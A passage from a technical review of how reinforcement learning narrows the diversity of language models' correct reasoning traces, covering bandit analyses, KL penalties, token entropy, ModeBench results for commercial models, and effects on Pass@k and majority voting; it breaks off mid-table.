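It matters whether a metric compares traces or final responses, because a reasoning model can reach the same conclusion by different calculations. One trace about Henry's cookies might work backwards and another solve the equation, but both could end with nearly the same short explanation and the answer 50. The distinct-trace rate would count two traces, while the semantic distance between the final responses would be close to zero.

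The starting point of the comparison matters even more. Karouzos and colleagues found that almost all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during SFT, and Zhou and Li began their comparison after SFT. Both studies found little change after that stage.

This agreement holds only if Zhou and Li tested the Think models, because the Instruct models lost considerably more diversity in the later stages. Zhou and Li don't specify which lineage they used.

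Zhou and Li conclude that training in stages can raise accuracy while preserving variety. The Olmo 3 results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow traces as much as it did in SimpleRL. They don't establish that the full sequence of stages preserved the base model's variety, because the comparison omits the Olmo 3 base model. They also don't establish that the stages caused the difference, since Olmo 3 and SimpleRL also differ in the underlying model, the training data and the reinforcement learning recipe. Olmo 3 did narrow by about 10% during reinforcement learning when measured by the entropy of the first calculation, which depends less on trace length than the distinct-trace rate does.

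Two smaller results give some idea of how much the starting model matters. Reinforcement learning made a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters more accurate on both GSM8K and MATH500, while the entropy of its first calculation rose slightly on GSM8K and fell slightly on MATH500. But starting with a varied model evidently doesn't guarantee varied responses after reinforcement learning. When Zhou and Li ran GRPO on a Countdown model that had first learned several solutions per puzzle through SFT, the average entropy of its responses was only 0.085 nats by the end of training.

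### ModeBench

Countdown is a single task with few solutions. ModeBench, a collection of puzzles by d'Aliberti and colleagues, tests whether the same thing happens on other kinds of tasks. Each of its five domains has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at the first difficulty level.

| Domain | Task | Solutions count as different if they have | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
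| Graph colouring | Complete a colouring in which connected points have different colours | Different colours at any point | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target with given numbers | Different calculations, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | Different returned divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing operations from a menu | Different intermediate equations | 5.0 |
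| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | Different ingredients | 18.2 |

The later levels contain harder problems, such as graphs with more missing colours, but use the same definition of a solution mode. The researchers chose the problems for levels 3 to 5 to be about as hard for progressively larger models as level 1 is for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

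They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the first level for eight passes, with 16 rollouts per problem. They used three algorithms: GRPO; Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation; and MaxRL, which gives correct rollouts more weight when they are rare. Across five domains, this gave 15 comparisons between the model before and after training, each with five training runs. The average probability that two correct outputs belonged to different modes (PCMD) fell in 14 of the 15.

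The loss was most extreme in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. These solutions differ only in which divisors they return, so the model may not have lost different ways of programming. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, nearly all of the eight responses to a Python problem were worded differently at the start of training. By the end, all eight were identical on every problem, in all five training runs.

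The smallest model also lost the most variety overall. Where the researchers could measure PCMD before and after training with Dr. GRPO or GRPO, it fell by about 99% on average for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by 51% to 65% for Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

Small samples are unlikely to explain the falls in PCMD. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new responses per problem from all three models for graph colouring and PantryPlan. PCMD was lower after Dr. GRPO than before training in all 30 combinations of model, domain and training run.

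On ModeBench, models give only an answer, with no reasoning before it. These models still narrowed their choice of solution during reinforcement learning, so this narrowing doesn't require a long trace.

### Commercial models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models on the first three levels, with eight responses per problem. The table averages PCMD over the 13 combinations of domain and level for which every model gave enough correct answers. The last column converts it into an effective number of solutions.

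| Model | PCMD | Effective number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

All seven models mostly repeated one solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was correct in all 1,024 attempts at the third-level graph problems, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, the figure would have been about 19%.

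Drawing more samples from GPT-5.6 Sol helped little. Its 512 responses per problem included an average of 1.7 to 2.6 colourings per graph, depending on the level. In Python, they included an average of 3.8 sets of divisors out of about 222 at the first level, and 1.3 out of about 355 at the third. Responses to PantryPlan were more varied, with five to seven of the 16 or 17 known combinations of ingredients.

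The models also preferred different solutions. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, four responses from each model together contained more distinct solutions than eight responses from either model alone did on average. The puzzles evidently don't have one obvious solution that every model picks.

Some of the concentration comes from the prompts. The standard MathIR prompts at the second and third levels include guidance on the order of operations. When the researchers removed this guidance, eight correct responses from GPT-5.6 Sol contained, on average, almost one more distinct solution at both levels. GPT-5.4 gained 0.8 solutions at the second level and 0.2 at the third. The effect for Grok 4.3 was unclear.

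Reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect on variety. Turning reasoning off raised PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.293 to 0.426 for Kimi K3, lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and changed it little for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. All five models solved fewer problems without reasoning. In the board games that Sha and colleagues studied, by contrast, reasoning usually narrowed a model's choice of move.

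The test covers only finished products, with no checkpoints from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much variety these models lost in training or at which stage.

At least five of the seven models also now have successors. Two of those successors were in the test themselves: GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5, which followed Claude Opus 4.8. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) compares the still newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In both pairs within the test, the newer model was less varied than the older one, but two pairs are too few to predict whether the current models are even less varied.

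## Why does reinforcement learning favour one trace when many are correct?

Reinforcement learning favours one trace mainly because the training samples come from the model itself. A correct trace that is already common appears in more samples, so its probability grows faster than that of an equally correct but rarer trace. A KL penalty can limit this effect, but it can't restore variety the model has already lost.

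The reward does not favour one correct trace over another. When every correct trace earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct traces. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that any policy that produces only correct traces therefore gets the highest possible score, whether it always produces the same one or spreads its probability evenly over a hundred. The concentration on one trace must come from the steps that training takes to reach that score.

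### A bandit with several good arms

Dang and colleagues study these steps in a bandit, a simplified problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives its reward. Each of $K$ good arms pays 1 and stands for a correct trace, and a single bad arm pays 0. As in the earlier example with three traces, a softmax turns the arms' scores $\theta_i$, called logits, into probabilities $p_i$. Averaged over the possible draws, one REINFORCE step changes a logit by

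$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_i] = \eta\, p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{R} = \sum_j p_j R_j$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose there are two good arms, A and B, and a bad arm, C. The average reward is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

| Arm | Probability | Reward minus average | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.16$\eta$ |
| B (good) | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.08$\eta$ |
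| C (bad) | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.24$\eta$ |

A and B are equally good, but A's logit rises twice as fast because the policy draws A twice as often. With $\eta = 1$, the expected step changes the three probabilities to 0.47, 0.22 and 0.31. Both good arms become more likely, but A goes from 2 to 2.17 times as likely as B.

In general, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by $\eta\, p_C\,(p_A - p_B)$ per step. This growth slows as the bad arm's probability approaches zero, so the final mix depends on how much A gains before the policy stops making errors. The table shows A's share of the good draws if the policy follows the expected updates in small steps. In both cases, A starts twice as likely as B.

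| Accuracy reached | A's share, starting from 60% accuracy | A's share, starting from 1% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | | 67% |
| 60% | 67% | 92% |
| 90% | 76% | 96% |
| 99% | 89% | 99% |

Concentration is much stronger on a question that the model rarely solves at first. While both good arms are rare, A's logit rises twice as fast as B's, so A dominates before B has gained much. GRPO's expected updates also raise each good arm's logit in proportion to its probability, so they take the model through the same mixes of arms, though at a different speed.

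The policy approaches a single arm more and more slowly. Starting from 60% accuracy with $\eta = 0.1$, REINFORCE's expected updates take about 70 steps to reach 90% accuracy, 600 steps to reach 99% and 5,400 to reach 99.9%. At 99.9% accuracy, A's share is still only 96%.

### What sampling noise adds

If A and B started with equal probabilities, the expected updates would keep them equal. But real updates use random draws, which soon put one arm ahead. The version of REINFORCE that Dang and colleagues analyse doesn't subtract a baseline, so it keeps changing the policy even when only good arms are left.

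Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5 and C has almost none. Drawing A multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^{\eta}$, and drawing B divides it by the same amount, so the logarithm of the ratio follows a random walk with no preferred direction. But once A reaches 0.99, 99% of draws are A, and each raises the logarithm by only $0.02\eta$. So the policy moves away from an even mix quickly and then stays close to one arm for a long time.

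Dang and colleagues state a stronger result. Without a KL penalty and with a small enough step size, they say, the probability of one good arm converges to 1 under both REINFORCE and GRPO. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The bad arm's logit never rises, so its probability falls to zero.
2. Among the good arms, those with higher probability receive larger expected increases.
3. Sampling noise prevents the policy from settling on a mixture.
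4. The combined probability of the other arms, divided by the leader's, therefore shrinks on average at every step and converges to zero.

The last step of the proof has a gap. With two equal arms, the ratio of the trailing arm's probability to the leader's is equally likely to be multiplied by $e^{\eta}$ or $e^{-\eta}$. The average of these factors is greater than 1, so the ratio doesn't shrink on average. For REINFORCE, then, the proof doesn't rule out another arm taking the lead late in training. The weaker conclusion, that the policy spends more and more of its time close to a single arm, still seems sound.

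Simulations support that weaker conclusion. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three started out equally likely, one came to dominate in each of the five runs. It was the first output in three runs and each of the other two in one run. When the starting shares were 41%, 32% and 27%, the output with the largest share came to dominate every time.

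After 300 steps, the runs had still not concentrated entirely on one correct output. In the runs with the slight initial lead, the entropy among correct outputs ended at about 32% of its maximum, equivalent to 1.4 equally common outputs. With a 4:2:1 starting ratio, it ended at 16%, equivalent to about 1.2 outputs.

### Why GRPO may stop before it reaches one trace

GRPO changes the policy only when a group contains both correct and wrong traces. With eight traces per group, this happens in 57% of groups at an accuracy of 90%, in 8% at 99% and in 0.8% at 99.9%. The advantage of a correct trace also shrinks as errors become rarer, from 1 when four of the eight traces are correct to 0.38 when seven are.

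Both proofs leave out part of this slowdown. Lochab and colleagues conclude that the most common correct trace pulls ahead at an increasing rate, but they treat the advantage as constant. Dang and colleagues derive a lower bound on GRPO's sampling noise by assuming that every group includes an error. If the model almost always answers a question correctly, training may well end while the model still uses several correct traces for it.

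A different problem for rare traces is that they are seldom sampled. A trace with probability 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and one with probability 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. d'Aliberti and colleagues show in a similar model that as a solution's probability approaches zero, so does its expected contribution to the update. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at this point, but in the bandit, recovery is still possible, though very unlikely.

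The bandit also gives every trace its own logit, whereas all of a language model's traces depend on the same weights. Training on one question can therefore narrow the traces for another, even one so easy that its groups no longer produce updates. It can also make a neglected method more likely again if that method helps on other questions. The bandit explains how a small lead grows, but it can't be used to predict how much variety a particular model will lose.

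### The effect of a KL penalty

Dang and colleagues' second theorem concerns REINFORCE with a KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point $p^{(0)}$. If training converges, the final probabilities satisfy

$$p_i^* \propto p_i^{(0)}\, e^{R_i/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. All good arms have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. For the three arms above, this gives:

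| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | practically 0 |

A weaker penalty removes more errors, but A remains twice as likely as B. The KL penalty preserves the variety among correct traces but never increases it. If SFT has already reduced B to one correct trace in a hundred, B stays at that proportion. Dang and colleagues see this as a reason to start reinforcement learning from a varied policy.

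The theorem describes where training ends if it converges, but doesn't prove that it converges. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty pulls the model only weakly back towards the original proportions, so a short run may end before the penalty has corrected the effects of sampling.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, because it compares the resulting policy with an even spread over all correct solutions, while Dang and colleagues compare it with the starting policy. By that standard, the penalty fails whenever the reference policy favours some correct solutions over others, and lowering $\beta$ doesn't make the rare ones more likely relative to the common ones.

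GX-Chen and colleagues also show that when the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can make one trace far more likely than another. If two traces start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.001$, the one with a reward of 1 ends up about 22,000 times as likely as the one with a reward of 0.99. Rewards of exactly 0 or 1 avoid this problem, but a small bonus for brevity or formatting would reintroduce it.

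### Correct traces that the sample misses

The formula assumes that the reward of every trace is known. In practice, developers only learn the rewards of the traces they sample. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which developers draw one set of traces from the base policy and check them. Every correct trace in the set gets an estimated reward of 1, and all other traces get 0, including correct ones that were not sampled. Training then maximises this estimated reward with a KL penalty.

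They prove that the more likely a correct trace was under the base policy, the more likely training is to raise its probability, an effect they call selection bias. Suppose two correct traces, A and B, have probabilities of 5% and 0.5%. A set of 100 samples includes A 99% of the time but B only 39% of the time. If both are in the set, A remains ten times as likely as B. If B is missing and $\beta = 0.1$, training treats B as an error, and A becomes about 220,000 times as likely as B.

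Selection bias explains how a policy can lose correct traces despite a KL penalty. The single round of sampling makes the effect look more severe than it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model generates new rollouts at every step. There, a trace missed at one step can still be sampled later, though this becomes less likely as its probability falls.

Gai and colleagues also prove a reinforcement bias, in which each correct trace gains probability in proportion to what it had before, when all the correct traces are known during training. The correct traces take this probability from the wrong ones and stay in the same proportions to each other. For example, if A rises from 5% to 50% and B from 0.5% to 5%, A gains 45 percentage points and B only 4.5, but A is still ten times as likely as B. Gai and colleagues say that this bias sharpens the distribution, but in this model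 only selection bias reduces the variety among correct traces.

### Outcomes that many traces reach

Several traces can lead to the same final outcome, such as the same molecule or the same program. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the probabilities $p_i$ of whole outcomes. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward continuously, then

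$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average. This is the expected bandit step in continuous time. For arms A and B above, the right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward. Their proof covers only the expected reward, although they claim that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties. A KL penalty would add another term to the equation, and Dang and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the policy can then settle on a mixture. Sinha and colleagues also describe the ratio as growing exponentially, which requires the advantages to stay above zero. For equally correct outcomes, the advantages vanish as accuracy approaches 100%. In the example with two good arms, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of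 the number of steps.

In one experiment, two outcomes on a grid earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. If all paths were equally likely at the start, the first outcome would be five times as common. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples reached the one with more paths. The experiment didn't involve language, but a mathematical method that a model can word in many ways might have the same advantage over one it can word in only a few.

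Sinha and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 on three kinds of puzzle with several valid answers. After GRPO with a KL penalty, the model's samples contained 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group of samples raised these shares to 44%, 90% and 61%. This is good evidence that frequency affects the result, since the comparison otherwise used the same rewards and number of samples. But without figures for the model before training, the comparison doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed.

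### Policy entropy and accuracy

Researchers often track concentration during training with policy entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it while training 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Entropy fell sharply at the start and then declined towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

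They found that a curve with two fitted constants described the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ in each run:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, accuracy is 23% at an entropy of 1, 34% at 0.5 and 40% at zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the predicted ceiling is $b - a$. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

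To explain the fall, they derive how one small step changes the entropy of a softmax policy:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}\big(\log p_i,\; p_i a_i\big)$$

Entropy falls if the options that are already likely also tend to have high advantages, and rises if training reinforces unlikely ones. In a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance between likelihood and advantage stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy questions. A small number of tokens contributed most of it. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

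The curve is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Both quantities change steadily during a run, so a smooth curve could fit them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues also broke the pattern by restraining updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. Entropy stayed much higher, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. An ordinary entropy bonus and a KL penalty could also keep entropy stable, but neither improved accuracy. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because studies with other starting models or off-policy training data found different entropy patterns.

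*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were more poorly calibrated. It also reports that the entropy of both responses and prompts fell during training, and that prompt entropy fell faster on the kinds of prompt used in training than on others.

### Why token entropy is not trace diversity

Token entropy measures all the unpredictability in a text, including choices of wording that don't affect the solution. Suppose one model always uses the same method in traces of 100 tokens, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 20 positions. Its average entropy is 0.2 bits per token, and it can write about a million different texts. A second model, whose traces are also 100 tokens long, chooses between two equally likely methods with its first token and then writes a fixed solution. Its average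 entropy is 0.01 bits per token, although it uses twice as many methods.

An average over the whole trace can miss the loss of diversity that matters most. On Countdown, most of the narrowing happened at the first number and operation, which are a tiny part of a long trace. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps, such as "first", "because" and "however". Some of these words may introduce a different method, but others only connect sentences.

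Entropy also includes uncertainty about wrong answers. In the bandit example, an expected step with $\eta = 0.1$ slightly raises the entropy over the three arms, from 1.055 to 1.056 nats, because the bad arm starts out as likely as A and loses probability. At the same time, A's lead over B grows. In Lochab and colleagues' simulation, an entropy bonus kept the correct outputs varied but increased errors. Once all rollouts in a group are correct, GRPO's reward term is zero, so only the bonus still acts, and it pushes probability towards both correct and wrong outputs.

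## How does concentration on one trace affect success over many attempts?

Concentration lowers Pass@k when a model becomes consistently wrong on problems it used to solve some of the time. Pass@1 can still rise, because the model also becomes consistently right on other problems. If the lost traces were only other ways to reach a correct answer the model still gives, Pass@k may not change.

### An example with two problems

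Chen and colleagues point out that Pass@1 and Pass@k always rise and fall together on a single problem, because $1-(1-p)^k$ increases with $p$. They can move in opposite directions only when averaged over several problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the model's success probability from 0.5 to 0.95 on the first and from 0.5 to 0.15 on the second.

| | Before (0.5 and 0.5) | After (0.95 and 0.15) |
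|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Pass@2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Pass@4 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Pass@16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pass@64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four of four samples correct | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Before training, the model solved the first problem within four samples 94% of the time, so training could raise that rate by at most six percentage points. On the second problem, training lowered the success rate within four samples from 94% to 48%. The loss disappears by 64 samples because the model still solves the second problem occasionally. If it never solved that problem, Pass@k would never exceed 0.5. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar two-problem curves to explain how reinforcement learning can raise Pass@k at low $k$ and lower it at high $k$.

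The last row shows the benefit of concentration. A user who needs the same task done correctly every time is better off with the second model.

### A bound based on the mean and variance

Dang and colleagues relate Pass@k to two statistics of the test set. Let $\rho_x$ be the model's Pass@1 on problem $x$. The average probability that all $k$ samples fail is $\mathbb{E}[(1-\rho_x)^k]$. For $k \geq 2$, the function $z^{k/2}$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its mean over all problems can't be smaller than its value at the mean of $z$. Setting $z = (1-\rho_x)^2$ gives

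$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\rho_x)^k\big] \;\geq\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\rho_x)^2\big]\Big)^{k/2}$$

The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Pass@}k] \;\leq\; 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho_x)\Big)^{k/2}$$

Dang and colleagues call the mean error the bias. The variance measures how much success differs between problems, not how much the traces for one problem differ. Training lowers the bound if it increases this variance by more than it reduces the squared bias.

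In the two-problem example, training lowers the mean error from 0.5 to 0.45, which reduces its square by about 0.05, but it raises the variance from 0 to 0.16. At $k = 2$ the inequality is an equality, so the formula gives the exact values, 0.75 before training and 0.64 after. At $k = 4$ it gives 0.94 before training, which is still exact because the variance is zero, and 0.87 after training, when the true value is 0.74.

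When $k > 2$, Pass@k can rise even if the bound falls. Suppose a model has no chance of solving 10% of problems and solves each of the others with probability 5/9. After training, it solves half of the problems with probability 0.3 and half with probability 0.7. Pass@1 is 0.5 in both cases. The variance rises from 0.028 to 0.040, and the bound on Pass@4 falls from 0.92 to 0.916. But Pass@4 itself rises slightly, from 0.865 to 0.876, and Pass@16 rises from 0.90 to almost 1, because each attempt now has at least a 0.3 chance of solving any given problem.

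Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that if success probabilities across problems move apart while their mean stays the same, Pass@k can only fall. The last example doesn't meet this condition, because the hardest problem became easier.

### Why success splits towards 0 and 1

Dang and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B's traces to plot histograms of its error rate $1-\rho_x$ on each GSM8K question at successive SFT checkpoints. The average error fell during training, but the model was almost always right or almost always wrong on a growing share of questions.

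Concentration on one answer pushes a model's success rate on a problem toward 0 or 1. If the model gives one answer with probability $q$, its success rate is at least $q$ if that answer is correct and at most $1-q$ if it is wrong. With $q = 0.95$ on every problem, each problem's success rate is either at least 0.95 or at most 0.05.

The variance of Pass@1 also rose in their AIME experiment. Since Pass@16 and Pass@32 didn't fall there, the gain in average accuracy must have outweighed the wider spread. However, the AIME histogram is less reliable because it covers so few problems.

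Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, analyses the extreme case in which the model commits entirely to one type of trace, either correct or wrong. If the model previously solved each problem in a group 10% of the time, committing to a correct trace raises Pass@1 on a problem from 0.1 to 1, and committing to a wrong one lowers it to 0. Average Pass@1 therefore improves if the model commits correctly on more than 10% of the problems. Pass@16 also becomes 1 or 0, but it started at 0.81, so its average improves only if the model commits correctly on more than 81% of them. The calculation shows how the same change can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@16, though Zhou doesn't claim that GRPO always leads to full commitment.

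*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on tasks that require many actions. Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, made 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Tasks solved in | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 attempts | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| No attempts | 12.4% | 44.0% |

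The two versions used different prompts and tool interfaces, and Google hasn't fully disclosed the training recipe, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of this split. Oh and colleagues also chose to highlight this example, which comes from the model family with the strongest concentration.

Retries only help with tasks in the middle row. To measure the value of retries, Oh and colleagues add up the differences between Pass@K and Pass@k for every $k$ smaller than $K$. The total equals the average number of failed attempts before the first success, counting a task as zero if it stays unsolved after $K$ attempts. In the two-problem example with $K = 4$, the total falls from 0.69 to 0.34. They prove that if training moves a share $\lambda$ of tasks, chosen regardless of original difficulty, to a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, the total shrinks by the same share. In real training,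 which tasks move probably does depend on difficulty, since a model is more likely to become reliable on tasks it already solves often.

When there are many samples, the problems with the lowest success rates matter most. Bay and Yearick describe success rates across problems with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of unsolved problems then shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $k$ is the number of samples per problem and a smaller $\alpha$ means that more problems have success rates near zero. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many samples when $\alpha = 1$ and 32 times as many when $\alpha = 0.2$.

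### Different routes to the same answer

Pass@k depends on the total probability of correct traces for each problem, however that probability is divided among them. If a model has two correct methods with probability 0.3 each and replaces them with one that has probability 0.6, Pass@k stays the same for every k. Ten different derivations of the same wrong answer help no more than one, so a model could have high operation and semantic diversity on a problem and still never solve it.

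In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and another with SFT on the shortest correct trace among the model's own eight rollouts for each question. They tested both versions on 100 questions.

| | GRPO | SFT on own traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct three-word sequences in correct traces | 0.44 | 0.51 |
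| Pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| Pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 |

Correct traces were less varied after GRPO, and cutting them all to the same length barely changed the difference. Yet the two models showed no clear difference in Pass@8 or Pass@32, though the experiment could have missed differences of two or three percentage points. The diversity measure used three-word sequences, which reflect wording more than method. The experiment still illustrates that similar Pass@k scores are not evidence of similar diversity.

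Losing a correct method lowers Pass@k if the remaining method fails on problems that the lost one solves. Suppose method A solves only the first of two problems, method B solves only the second, and the model uses each half the time. If it starts using A 95% of the time on both problems, average Pass@1 stays at 0.50 but average Pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.59. This may be why Lee and colleagues found a higher Pass@16 with four approaches than with one, even though the expected accuracy per solution was the same.

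### Majority voting

Many users who cannot check answers choose the most common one among the samples. As the number of samples grows, this vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Bay and Yearick show that its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. They analysed 256 published samples per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At least one sample was correct on 88% of problems, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

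Voting can succeed even when most samples are wrong. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which the correct answer makes up only 20% of the samples but wins because the wrong answers all differ. Such wins were common in the Llama data. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so more than half of the successful votes came from problems where most samples were wrong.

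If concentration only makes the model more confident in the answer that was already most common, majority voting reaches the same result with fewer samples. Pass@1 then approaches the accuracy of the vote, and voting adds less. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that this gap narrowed on 134 difficult MATH-500 problems after 20 steps of training that rewarded agreement with the majority answer. Single-sample accuracy rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, while the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 50.3% to 58.5%, so the benefit of voting shrank from 32 percentage points to 21. The higher accuracy of the vote suggests that training also made the correct answer the most common one on some problems where it had not been before.

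But if errors concentrate on one wrong answer, the vote can change from right to wrong. Suppose the probabilities in the problem about pens and pencils change as follows.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Five other wrong answers, each | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Both Pass@1 and Pass@k improve, but a large vote now returns 17 instead of 27.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree. Each of the two Qwen3 models tested had the same weights with reasoning mode on and off, so the results show an effect of reasoning, not of fine-tuning. Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

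Voting was only slightly less effective overall, because reasoning also made errors less frequent. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples makes a majority vote less likely to be correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this was true of most problems when small models were tested on a hard science benchmark. Average accuracy can still improve, because voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a problem with a 20% success rate, but can raise it by up to 40 points on one with a 60% success rate.

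### Choosing a sample with a reward model

Another way to choose an answer is to score each sample with a reward model and return the highest-scoring one. Unlike voting, this can select a correct answer that appears only once. Its accuracy can't exceed Pass@k, because it fails whenever every sample is wrong, as happens when a model repeats the same mistake in all of them.

The benefit of variety depends on how good the reward model is. In the two-problem example with four samples, choosing with a perfect reward model would give a success rate of 0.94 for the varied model and 0.74 for the concentrated one. Choosing at random would give 0.50 and 0.55, respectively. If a reward model closes the same fraction of the gap between random and perfect choice for both, the varied model has the higher success rate once that fraction exceeds about one fifth.

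Real reward models can be far worse than a perfect selector at choosing among samples. Brown and colleagues found that selection with such models barely improved beyond 100 samples. Dang and colleagues still got 5% to 7% better results on MATH500 when they selected from the samples of a more varied version of Gemma-2-2B, which they made by averaging early and late checkpoints. The advantage over the final checkpoint grew with the number of samples. Averaging also generally raised Pass@1 in their experiments, so greater variety may explain only part of the improvement.

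### How many attempts go to repeated answers?

Independent samples often repeat an answer that has already failed. Dang and colleagues estimated how much this repetition reduces success by comparing ordinary sampling with an oracle that has access to the model's probability for each final answer. The oracle tries each answer once, from most to least probable, without information about which one is correct.

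Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. Two ordinary samples include it 51% of the time, while the oracle always finds it on the second try. If the third answer is correct, two samples include it 19% of the time, while the oracle does not find it in two tries. The oracle is the best strategy on average only if answers to which the model assigns higher probability are also correct more often.

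The table shows the results on GSM8K. The first two rows use the best SFT checkpoint for each score.

| Checkpoint | Method | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
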